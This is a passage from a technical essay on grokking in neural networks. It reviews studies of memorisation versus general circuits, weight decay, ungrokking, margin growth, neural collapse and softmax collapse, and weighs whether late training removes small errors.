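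**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs with only the key frequencies removed. It isolates memorisation, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive the removal. If it is high, the network's answers on the training pairs have come to depend on the general circuit.

A hypothetical example with two possible answers shows why both are needed. Suppose the memorised part and the general circuit each increase the right answer's lead over the wrong one on a training pair. On an unseen pair, the general circuit still supports the right answer, but the memorised part supports the wrong one as strongly as it supports the right one on the training pair.

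| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from the memorised part | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Lead from the general circuit | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Training loss | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Excluded loss | 0.000006 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Restricted loss | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |
| Test loss | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.0001 |

The total lead on the training pair is 15 throughout, so the training loss stays the same. In the middle column, the general circuit alone would answer the unseen pair correctly with a loss of 0.002, but the memorised part still outweighs it, so the network gets the pair wrong.

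### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

In the real run, the first phase lasted until about epoch 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the test loss and the restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorising the training data, and its answers did not depend on the frequencies that its final algorithm uses.

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the sum of squared weights shrank. Nanda and colleagues call this period circuit formation. On the training pairs, the network was moving smoothly from remembering answers to computing them, a change that neither the training loss nor the test loss revealed.

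The test loss dropped in the third phase, cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The excluded loss levelled off, the restricted loss kept falling, and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply as the network lost its memorised answers. The general circuit was already in place by then, and the visible jump came when memorisation stopped interfering with it. Consistent with this, accuracy with only the key frequencies improved before the full network's accuracy did.

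The four other runs went through the same phases. All finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. Calculating the two measures requires the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can describe a run afterwards but can't predict when the next one will grok.

The gradual change counts against Beren Millidge's suggestion, which Nanda and colleagues cite, that grokking might occur when a network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it happens on one that generalizes. They trained without sampling noise, and their measures moved steadily in one direction for thousands of epochs. This supports the first half of the objection to weak selection, that a network on a plateau can be under sustained pressure.

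### Simplification, not purging

That pressure removed a large error on unseen pairs. In the run that Balcells plotted, the training loss was below 0.000001 after about 1,000 epochs, so later restructuring could lower it by less than 0.000001 in total. The test loss fell from roughly the level of uniform guessing, 4.73, to below 0.000001, which is more than a million times the largest possible remaining improvement on the training pairs.

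The memorised answers were correct on every training pair, and the training loss does not cover the other 8,939. A network that gets nearly all of those wrong can have the same training loss as one that gets them right, so the wrong answers are not a deviation in the sense that matters for weak selection. They are also not a subtle flaw, like a slight bias towards the first option on a menu. Weight decay replaced one way of fitting the training pairs with another that needs smaller weights, and the new way happened to be right on the other pairs too. The runs with no regularizer never grokked, which fits this reading.

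Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on five-digit addition with fresh random examples at every step. There are ten billion possible pairs, so the network almost never saw the same one twice, and a wrong rule kept producing errors in training. The training and test losses coincided, and both fell in visible steps as the network learned one digit after another. When the researchers limited training to 700 fixed examples, the gap between the two losses and the late drop in test loss returned. The late drop thus appears when the training data leave out the cases on which the old solution fails, so that purging has no errors to act on.

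### What cleanup leaves behind

The final network still contains components that raise its loss. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from its scores, its loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. The same deletion lowered the loss by 70 to 74% in the four other runs. For permutations, Chughtai and colleagues reduced test loss by 70% when they kept only the parts of the scores that the algorithm predicts.

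A small harmful residue survived 26,000 epochs after cleanup, which would suggest weak selection if the residue raised the training loss. But Nanda and colleagues call the figure of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ a test loss, and they compute test loss on the pairs outside the training set. On that reading, the figure measures harm only on pairs that the training loss doesn't cover, so it isn't evidence about purging.

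This loss could also cover all 12,769 pairs, since the deletion operates on the scores for all of them, though that reading is less natural. Balcells computes the final loss over all pairs and gets a similar value, 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. Even so, 70% of the pairs are unseen in training. If the training pairs had no more than the average loss, they could account for at most 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the fall of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so more than half of the improvement would still come from unseen pairs.

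The residue might even help on the training pairs. Over 26,000 epochs, weight decay alone would shrink a component by a factor of about 200 billion, so something must be keeping the residue in place. One possibility is that the residue is leftover memorisation that still lowers the training loss slightly, so training would not remove it.

The other candidate is imprecision in the circuit itself. The identity for cos(A + B) needs equal weights on its two products, but for k = 42 the network's weights are 64.6 and 68.5. He and colleagues also prove that in their two-layer network, ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, leak a little of their frequency into its multiples. The weights that the circuit needs may produce by-products like these.

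Measuring the training loss with and without the residue would distinguish the two explanations. A rise after deletion would point to useful memorisation, and a fall would point to a real deviation that training left in place, one that raised the loss by at most a few ten-millionths. The 70% figure alone is compatible with weak selection but isn't evidence for it.

### Revisions to the three phases

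*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) places the start of the general solution even earlier. Swaroop trained a network with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97, again using 30% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1. When the network first reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs, it got 0% of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop then measured each neuron's strongest frequency and its phase (where in its cycle the wave starts), and rebuilt the network from ideal waves with those values. The rebuilt network got 85.2% of the unseen pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights got about 1%, which is chance level, so the procedure alone did not produce the right answers.

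Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. This slightly overstates the result, because the rebuilding also gave every neuron the same amplitude and removed the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its input. When networks rebuilt from this early point kept their original amplitudes and biases, their accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%. By the end of memorisation, the network had largely learned the frequencies and phases but not the balance between neurons.

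The same study shows that a network can contain a general solution that its outputs don't reflect. Swaroop gave 30% of the training pairs random wrong answers and trained for at least 50,000 steps. The network ended with 0.4% accuracy on unseen pairs, while the version rebuilt from its frequencies and phases reached 95.8%. The network can fit the wrong answers only by memorising them, so removing the memorised part would raise the training loss. Longer training therefore created no pressure to improve accuracy on unseen pairs.

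He and colleagues explain the later phases differently. They trained their two-layer network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2. The network finished memorising by about step 2,200. The test loss then dropped sharply while the parameter norm was still growing. Weight decay alone could not produce this pattern, so they infer that the loss gradient was still scaling up the useful frequency in each neuron while weight decay pruned the others. The norm fell only after about step 10,000, in a slow final cleanup driven by weight decay alone.

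In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the weights shrank during both circuit formation and cleanup. So the loss gradient can contribute to late change even when the training loss is close to zero, which gives the objection some support. But in He and colleagues' network, the gradient mostly made correct answers more confident, and the errors that disappeared were on pairs outside the training set.

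The number of phases also depends on what one measures. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) tracked how much information groups of neurons carry jointly and how much they duplicate. The researchers also found three main phases, in which the network learns separate features, combines them, and then drops the combinations it doesn't need. With weak weight decay they counted five, because the network failed to combine features the first time and succeeded later.

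The delay depends on the amount of training data and the size of the network. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay when they trained on 60% or more of the pairs, or on 30% of the pairs modulo 401. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied the size of small transformers that learned modular division from half of the table. Smaller networks generalised without a delay, even when they could memorise the whole training set. The delay became consistent at roughly the size where networks memorised random answers faster than they learned to divide. From this, they predicted that no size would grok reliably for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

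## Weight decay and the competition between memorising and generalising circuits

In the modular addition runs, weight decay replaced memorised answers with a rule that needed smaller weights. With few enough training examples, though, memorising the answers needs smaller weights than the rule does. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) worked out when weight decay favours each solution. They predicted that a network that had learned to add would lose the ability if they kept training it on fewer examples, and their experiments confirmed this.

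### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues describe training as lowering the sum of the training loss and a penalty on the parameter norm:

total loss = L + (λ/2)‖w‖²

L is the cross-entropy loss and ‖w‖ is the parameter norm. Training settles where the reduction in L from larger scores balances the penalty on the larger weights needed to produce them.

Suppose the network contains two circuits that both give the right answers on the training data, one by memorising them and the other by applying a general rule. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the output it produces for a given parameter norm. Training can lower the total loss by weakening the less efficient circuit and strengthening the other.

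According to Varma and colleagues, a network groks if it can form both a memorising circuit and a general one, and the general circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. In their account, the network switches to the general circuit because of its efficiency, but does so late because that circuit takes longer to develop.

The researchers used a small simulation to check that these conditions are enough to delay generalisation. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, and training could adjust only the strength of each. Both tables were right on the training examples, but on the test examples the general table was right and the memorising table was confidently wrong. The general table needed a norm of 1 to produce a unit of output, while the memorising table needed 2. The general table also started from a point where it grew slowly. The memorising table therefore dominated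 at first. The general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then displaced it, so the test loss fell late. When the researchers raised the norm the general table needed to 4, it never grew. When they let both tables grow equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

The condition about speed fits Song and Ye's finding that the delay begins at about the network size where memorising becomes faster than learning the rule. Memorising time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. On their fitted curve, this time rises from about 15 epochs at 2% of capacity to about 3,600 at 51%.

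### Critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store something extra for almost every new training example. A generalising circuit that adds correctly already gives the right answer for the new example, so it doesn't need to change. The weight norm needed for memorising should therefore grow with the dataset, while the norm of the generalising circuit should not.

Suppose each memorised example adds 1 to the sum of the squared weights, while the general circuit adds 900 regardless of the number of examples.

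| Training examples | Norm needed to memorise | Norm of the general circuit | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 | Memorising |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | General |

The two circuits are equally efficient at the critical dataset size, which is 900 here. The strength of weight decay, λ, multiplies both penalties, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. Stronger weight decay should make a network switch sooner but should not change the critical size.

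Varma and colleagues tested the claim about norms with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random answers to get ones that only memorise, and on large datasets to get ones that only generalise, keeping from the second group the networks in which the rotation algorithm produced more than 95% of the size of the scores. For a given score on the right answer, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of training examples, while that of the generalising networks stayed level.

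The measurements varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Random answers may also make memorising look less efficient than it is. With real sums, a network can store one answer for both 50 + 70 and 70 + 50, but random answers to the two will usually differ.

The critical size also varies between tasks. In Nanda and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 401, networks trained on 10% of the table memorised those pairs and never generalised, although 10% is about 16,000 pairs, more than the entire table modulo 113. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which studies a model with only 12,000 parameters, reports that the share of the table needed for grokking depends more on the modulus than on the structure of the task.

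In some tasks, the mix of examples is what matters. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, such as "Ann's boss is Bo" and "Bo was born in Rome", and on conclusions that combine two of them, such as "Ann's boss was born in Rome". The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the unseen conclusions right. It got nearly all of them right after about 50 times as much training.

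If there are N basic facts and nine conclusions for each, a memorising circuit stores 10N items. The general circuit looks up one fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, so it stores at most 2N items, or a fifth as many, whatever the size of N. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that adding conclusions per fact sped up generalisation, but enlarging the dataset with that ratio fixed did not.

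Even after two million training steps, the network never learned to combine facts that had appeared only individually in its training data. The upper layers keep a copy of a fact only if a conclusion in the training data uses it as the second step of reasoning. Storing the other facts there would have increased the weight norm without any benefit on the training data.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

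If efficiency decides which circuit wins, a network that has already learned the rule should stop using it when the dataset becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues call this **ungrokking**. They trained networks to 100% accuracy on the full addition table, then continued training them on a small subset of it. In one set of 70 runs, the subsets ranged from 390 to 1,494 pairs. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With subsets of intermediate size, accuracy on the other pairs ended up middling.

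The researchers then repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay and plotted the final accuracy against the size of the subset. The curves overlapped almost perfectly, as predicted. They also tried nine other tasks, mostly modular arithmetic and combinations of permutations. Many of those networks ungrokked too, and for most tasks the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

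Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new examples, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the ungrokking experiments, the researchers only removed examples. The network's rule was still right on every remaining pair, but training replaced it with memorised answers that were wrong on almost all other pairs. Purging errors can't explain this, because the original network had none.

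Near the critical size, the theory allows two outcomes. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, and let P be the norm the circuit needs for one unit of output. If κ is at least 2, the total loss is lowest when the most efficient circuit produces all the output. If κ is below 2, the best solution is a mixture, in which each circuit's share is proportional to

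P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation uses κ = 1.2, which gives an exponent of −3. A circuit that needs twice as much parameter norm as its rival to produce a given output therefore ends up producing an eighth as much, and circuits that need the same norm produce equal amounts.

A network that combines memorising and generalising circuits of equal strength should have middling accuracy on new inputs. Varma and colleagues call this **semi-grokking**. To look for it, they trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped.

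Semi-grokking is much weaker evidence than ungrokking. Six networks are 3% of the sample, and the researchers guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

Varma and colleagues also call the critical size an oversimplification. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started from the general rule still had about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Where they compared training losses, the networks that started from the general rule always ended lower, so training from random weights can evidently miss the better solution.

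A result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with a threshold independent of weight decay. When they trained networks on 30% of the addition table modulo 53, only about 840 pairs, the networks generalised with λ = 5 but never with λ = 1. The researchers suggest that so few pairs can be memorised with small weights, so it takes stronger weight decay to favour the rule. But the runs with λ = 1 may have been too short. On 20% of the addition table modulo 113, about 2,550 pairs, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking within 40,000 epochs, but Varma and colleagues' networks learned the rule from fewer pairs over millions of epochs.

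### Other regularizers

If a regularizer selects the final solution, changing the regularizer should change the outcome. Nanda and colleagues trained their standard transformer without weight decay or any other regularizer. The network memorised its training pairs and never generalised. The excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the rotation circuit never formed. With weaker weight decay, grokking still happened but took longer.

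They then replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off each neuron with probability p during training. With p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, all three runs grokked. The networks still added by rotation, but less neatly. With p = 0.2, they used eight or nine key frequencies instead of the usual three to five, and cosines at those frequencies explained 71% to 74% of the variance in the scores, compared with 95% in the main network. The researchers suspect that dropout networks need redundancy because any neuron may be switched off, and that these runs were too short.

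None of the networks trained with an L1 penalty of strength 1, 10 or 100 grokked. Nanda and colleagues guess that this is because L1 concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas computing with rotations requires spreading it out.

However, L1 produced grokking for Notsawo and colleagues, who used a simpler network on addition modulo 97. Their theory covers weak penalties, and they warn that too strong a penalty may keep a network from fitting its data. Nanda and colleagues tried only strengths of 1 or more, so their penalty may have been too strong rather than the wrong kind.

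Notsawo and colleagues also got grokking with the nuclear norm, a penalty that favours weight matrices built from a few simple patterns. Weakening any of the penalties lengthened the delay before the network generalised. Under L1, the L2 norm of the parameters rose during generalisation, so generalisation does not depend on that norm shrinking. Which circuit counts as efficient depends on what the regulariser penalises.

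The right norm may not be enough for a transformer to generalise. Hidajat and colleagues built transformers with matching norms that still failed to do so because their attention layers did not pick out the relevant symbols.

The training method also affects how many neurons a network uses to carry out the rule. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31. With Adam and weight decay, the network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons for the rule, as measured by their outgoing weights. In neurons that received only a weak learning signal, weight decay outweighed that signal. When the researchers gave every neuron in the layer an equally strong signal, the network used about 254 neurons to run the same algorithm. The training loss was nearly the same, but test accuracy dropped from 99.8% to 97.6%.

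They also switched methods after a network had grokked. Over another 30,000 epochs, the circuit spread out or contracted to suit the new method, while test accuracy stayed above 95%. A network can therefore reorganise a great deal when there is hardly any error left to remove. The spread-out circuits were more robust to the loss of neurons, and the compact ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

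### Late change that worsens the fit

A strong enough regularizer can make a network abandon training answers it has already learned. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without a regularizer, a network could memorise the wrong answers and still get nearly all unseen pairs right. Some of its neurons followed the periodic pattern of the rule, and others stored the wrong answers. Removing the least periodic neurons lowered accuracy on the altered answers, but accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed high.

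With weight decay or dropout, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training pairs and the unseen ones. It then dropped the memorised exceptions and gave the true sums for the altered pairs, so its training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65%.

The altered answers were correct under the training objective, so this late change created deviations on about a third of the training examples, even though it was an improvement by the rule. The reduction in norm must have outweighed the increase in training loss. It does not always do so, since the memorised answers survived in Swaroop's network, where 30% of the training answers were wrong. When Doshi and colleagues made weight decay very strong, some networks learned the rule and then lost it as their weights collapsed towards zero, and accuracy fell on both training and unseen pairs.

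These results support the view that the network is simplifying its solution rather than purging small errors. The solution it ends up with depends on the regularizer and the size of the dataset, and can be worse than the one it had before. With enough examples, weight decay moves the network from memorised answers to the rule, but with too few it moves the network from the rule back to memorised answers. Both changes can happen without a reduction in training error.

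### Is wasted norm a small error?

Someone who thinks late change refutes weak selection can reply that the weight penalty is part of the objective. A network that memorises a large table doesn't minimise the total loss, because its weights have a larger norm than necessary. Training removes this excess even though it doesn't show in the training loss, so grokking is a case of training removing a small inefficiency.

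*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) points out that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay is exactly stochastic gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. But Nanda et al. and Varma et al. used AdamW, which rescales the loss gradient but not the weight decay, so its updates do not follow the gradient of that sum.

In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) analysed AdamW when it uses the whole training set at each step. They proved that if it converges, and the learning rate never rises and does not shrink too fast, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising training loss with no weight larger in magnitude than 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. This limits each weight separately rather than penalising the total norm. AdamW also steadily pulls every weight towards zero, so it can still be said to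 penalise the norm if that means only that training steadily pushes the norm down.

The removal of useless weights is a poor test of weak selection. A weight of size w that does nothing for the training loss still adds a penalty of ½λw², so it acts like a deviation of size w with curvature λ. At λ = 1, that curvature can be ten thousand times that of a bias that matters in only one training example in 10,000, and weight decay has no sampling noise. The weak-selection argument therefore predicts that the bias will survive and the useless weight will not, so the removal of useless weights doesn't contradict it.

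Training also seems to remove wasted norm slowly when the waste is slight. Near the critical dataset size, the generalising circuit has only a small advantage, and Varma and colleagues' networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs. Varma and colleagues leave open why the time to grok rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks. A natural guess is that the advantage shrinks too, which weakens the pressure to switch. If so, selection by the weight decay penalty can also be weak.

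A more basic problem with the reply is that correcting an error can increase the weight norm. Suppose λ = 0.01 and correcting a network's bias towards the first option on a menu adds 0.1 to the sum of its squared weights. This raises the penalty by 0.0005. If the bias is 0.01 and the curvature is 1, the correction lowers the training loss by only 0.00005. The total loss is then lower with the bias than without it, and a network that started with the correction would tend to lose it.

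Some errors are therefore optimal if the objective includes the weight-decay penalty. We can then say that training removes small avoidable increases in that objective, but not that it removes small errors. A prediction that trained systems will choose coherently depends on training removing the errors.

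## Delayed change without weight decay

Weight decay can't explain every case of late change. Nanda and colleagues' transformer never generalised without it, but the network in Power and colleagues' most dramatic run did. A force that comes from the training loss could remove small errors, so the objection to weak selection is stronger if the loss alone can restructure a network that already fits its data.

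### Margins that keep growing

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a classifier that gets every training example right still has a gradient. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out where that gradient leads in the simplest case. Their linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, and uses the sign of the total to choose between two classes. They trained it by gradient descent, with no regularizer, on data a straight boundary can separate. The margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest training example.

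Many boundaries separate the same two classes, and for any of them, scaling up the weights drives the loss towards zero. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent nevertheless always heads for the same boundary, the one with the widest margin. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the direction of the widest margin and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. As log t grows, the first term dominates and the starting weights stop mattering.

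The boundary moves because a correctly classified example with score z affects the weight update in proportion to roughly e^(−z). If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first has about seven times the effect of the second. Once the weights have grown fivefold, the scores are 50 and 60, and the ratio is about 22,000. The examples nearest the boundary therefore come to determine its direction, and training moves the boundary away from them.

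This happens very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the gap requires doubling log t, which means squaring the number of steps, from 1,000 to a million for the first halving and to a trillion for the second. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant step sizes and finds the same logarithmic rate.

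The loss drives the change here, even though a boundary with a narrower margin also makes no mistakes on the training data. The narrower margin requires larger weights to reach the same loss. A boundary with a margin of 1 has a loss of about e^(−20) when its weight norm is 20, and one with a margin of 0.9 reaches that loss at a norm of 22.2. Gradient descent therefore acts as an implicit regularizer, favoring wider margins much as weight decay does. The slowness of the change supports weak selection. A deviation in a curved valley shrinks by the same fraction at every step, whereas a boundary that is slightly off needs ever more steps for the same relative correction.

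Soudry and colleagues also trained a deeper network, without a regularizer, to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset:

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 400 and 4,000 the training loss fell by a factor of nearly 70, while the error on held-out photographs fell by only two in a thousand, which could be chance. The loss on those photographs rose because the network became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

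The optimizer also affects which boundary a model learns. On a small artificial dataset, a model trained with Adam separated the classes perfectly but had not found the widest margin after two million epochs.

### Neural collapse

Image classifiers reorganise in a more elaborate way after they have fitted their data. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven datasets for 300 or 350 epochs. They recorded the last layer's activations, the numbers a network computes for an image just before it chooses a class.

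After training accuracy reached about 99.9%, the activations for images of the same class kept converging on their class average. The class averages became equally long and equally far apart, so three of them would form an equilateral triangle. Eventually the networks were in effect assigning each image to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. Cross-entropy loss plausibly causes it, because the least confident training examples contribute most of the remaining loss, and moving their activations towards their class average reduces that loss.

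The effect on new images was small. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points across the 21 combinations of network and dataset between the point where training error reached zero and the last epoch. One network gained 3.0 points on the STL-10 dataset, another lost 2.7 on ImageNet, and three of the 21 got worse. These figures probably overstate the benefit of late training, because the researchers chose each network's learning rate by its test error in the last epoch. The networks also became more robust to small adversarial changes to an image, and most of that improvement came after they had fitted the training data.

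The study shows that networks reorganise after fitting their data. But because these networks were all trained with weight decay, it can't show that the loss alone causes the reorganisation.

### From fixed to changing features

A network's features are the quantities it computes from the input and combines into an answer. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes an account by Kumar and colleagues in which grokking is a slow shift from nearly fixed features to changing ones. At first the network fits its training data with features that have barely moved from their random starting values. Researchers call this lazy training. The network learns useful features only later, in what they call the rich regime.

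Large outputs encourage lazy training. If the network's output is multiplied by 100, a change in the weights that moves the raw output by 0.01 moves the final output by 1. The network can then fit its data with tiny changes to its weights, and its features hardly change.

Something still has to move the network out of this regime once it fits the data. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues observed the shift without a regularizer in shallow networks trained on squared error. Prieto and colleagues could lengthen or shorten the delay in such networks by varying the constant that multiplies the output. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy, no value they tried led to grokking without a regularizer. So the account describes what changes during the delay better than it explains why a network that already fits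 the data should change at all.

### One weak useful feature among useless ones

Gning and Dohmatob built a model simple enough to show when the loss alone can drive the change. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One input equals εy, so it reveals the label perfectly, but its size ε is small. The other d inputs are random numbers that have nothing to do with the label, which the researchers call nuisance features. The model predicts

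f = uv·(εy) + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

where the z's are the nuisance features and u, v and the w's are the weights. Write θ for εuv, the contribution of the useful feature. The ideal model has θ = 1 and sets every w to zero. Training starts with a small θ and minimises the squared error on n examples.

The nuisance features let the model memorise the training labels. With n = 400 examples and d = 360 nuisance features, some combination of them will closely match the labels by chance, but it will be useless on new examples. Even the best combination leaves a share q of the variation in the training labels unfitted. For random features, q is about 1 − d/n, which is 0.1 here.

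The model memorises quickly, because the nuisance features are much larger than the useful one. The useful feature grows slowly for two reasons: its gradient is proportional to ε, and memorising has already removed most of the error that would drive it. Without weight decay, once the nuisance weights have settled,

dθ/dt ≈ 2εq·θ(1 − θ)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The useful feature therefore takes a time of order 1/(εq) to grow. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, that is 1,000, or 2,000 steps at the learning rate of 0.5 that Gning and Dohmatob used. Starting from θ = 0.1, their formulas give roughly these values:

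| Steps | θ | Training loss | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after memorising | 0.1 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 2,200 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 63% |
| 4,400 | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 99.9% |
| 6,800 | 0.99 | 0.000005 | 100% |

Training accuracy is above 99.9% in every row. In simulations with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, the model reached 95% accuracy on new examples when the theory predicted.

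This late change is purging. The memorised solution leaves a training loss of 0.04, and gradient descent removes that solution without a regularizer. The loss drops by a factor of 8,000, though this would barely show on the usual graph. The model therefore provides the real example that the objection to weak selection needs, of an error that training corrects long after almost every training answer is right.

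It also shows that the correction slows down as the error adds less to the training loss. If the model ignores the useful feature and memorises as well as it can, its training loss is q/2. The time needed to learn the feature is proportional to 1/q. With 395 nuisance features instead of 360, q falls to about 1/80, so memorising leaves an eighth as much loss, and for a weak enough signal the useful feature takes eight times as long to learn. Accuracy on new examples lags even further behind, because fitting the labels more closely requires larger nuisance weights, which add more noise to the predictions.

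When there are more nuisance features than training examples, q is zero. Memorising those examples then removes all the training loss, so the gradient falls to zero and θ stops growing. The model therefore stays near chance on new examples, however long it trains.

Weight decay favours memorising in this model, as the circuit-efficiency account would predict. At ε = 0.01, relying on the useful feature alone requires u = v = 10, so those two squared weights add up to 200. With 400 examples and 800 nuisance features, the squared weights needed for memorising add up to only about 1. Weight decay therefore gradually erases what the model had learned of the useful feature.

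Strong weight decay can erase the useful feature even when memorising leaves some loss. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, θ ends up at

θ* = 1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if that number is negative. With εq = 0.001, a weight decay of λ = 0.0001 leaves θ at 0.9. A value of 0.0005 leaves it at 0.5, with 63% accuracy on new examples, and at 0.001 the feature disappears. The penalised objective then prefers a solution with a training loss of about 0.05 to one with almost none. Even the mildest of these values delays generalisation, raising the number of steps needed for 95% accuracy from about 3,800 to 5,100. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition runs, by contrast, it was weaker weight decay that lengthened the delay.

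The model's task is easier than a real network's, since the model receives the useful feature as an input and only has to amplify it. But an experiment by Prieto and colleagues suggests that q plays a similar role in real networks. In the usual version of modular addition, the input for each number is a long list of zeros with a single 1, which makes pairs easy to memorise. Prieto and colleagues replaced each list with a random code of 14 binary digits. This made memorising harder, and accuracy on the training and unseen pairs then rose together, without a regularizer.

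### Rounding errors that stop learning

Memorising can reduce cross-entropy loss to zero on a computer, although in theory some loss always remains. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network had fitted its training data, its updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up its scores without changing any answer. For the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.9, where 1 means they are identical.

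The scores eventually become too large for the arithmetic. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, adds up the exponentials of all the scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, when the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than about 16, this sum rounds to the right answer's own term. The right answer's probability then comes out as exactly 1, and its loss and the gradient on its score both come out as exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

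The scores of the wrong answers still receive small gradients, so learning might have continued. To check, the researchers removed the gradient on the right answers at epoch 6,000, while a network was in the middle of generalising, and the network stopped improving.

They then trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without a regularizer. A network trained on 40% of the pairs memorised them and made no progress on the rest. With more pairs, networks began to generalise but stopped when softmax collapse set in. The collapse came later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, as expected if rounding is the cause.

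The researchers' first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential with a function that changes much more gradually. If the right answer scores 20 and a wrong one −20, softmax makes the wrong answer about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as likely as the right one, but StableMax makes it 1/441 times as likely. With StableMax, the network trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without a regularizer, while its weight norm rose substantially. Rounding may also have reduced the gradient to zero in Nanda and colleagues' network, so their failure to get grokking without weight decay is weaker evidence than it seemed.

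The second remedy, an optimizer called ⊥Grad, removes the part of each update that points along the current weights. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps, with almost no delay. But steps at right angles to the weights hardly increase the weights' norm, so this method still controls the norm. Clauw and colleagues also controlled the norm in an experiment without weight decay, by holding it constant.

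StableMax therefore provides the better evidence that networks can grok without any explicit regularizer or limit on the norm. It still isn't evidence of purging, because the mistakes that disappeared were again on pairs outside the training data. The loss gradient kept changing the weights, and some implicit bias in training led the network to the rule. It is unclear exactly what that bias was. Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers losses that fall exponentially as the scores grow, while the loss under StableMax falls much more slowly. They mention follow-up work in which such slowly falling losses did not lead even a linear classifier to the widest margin.

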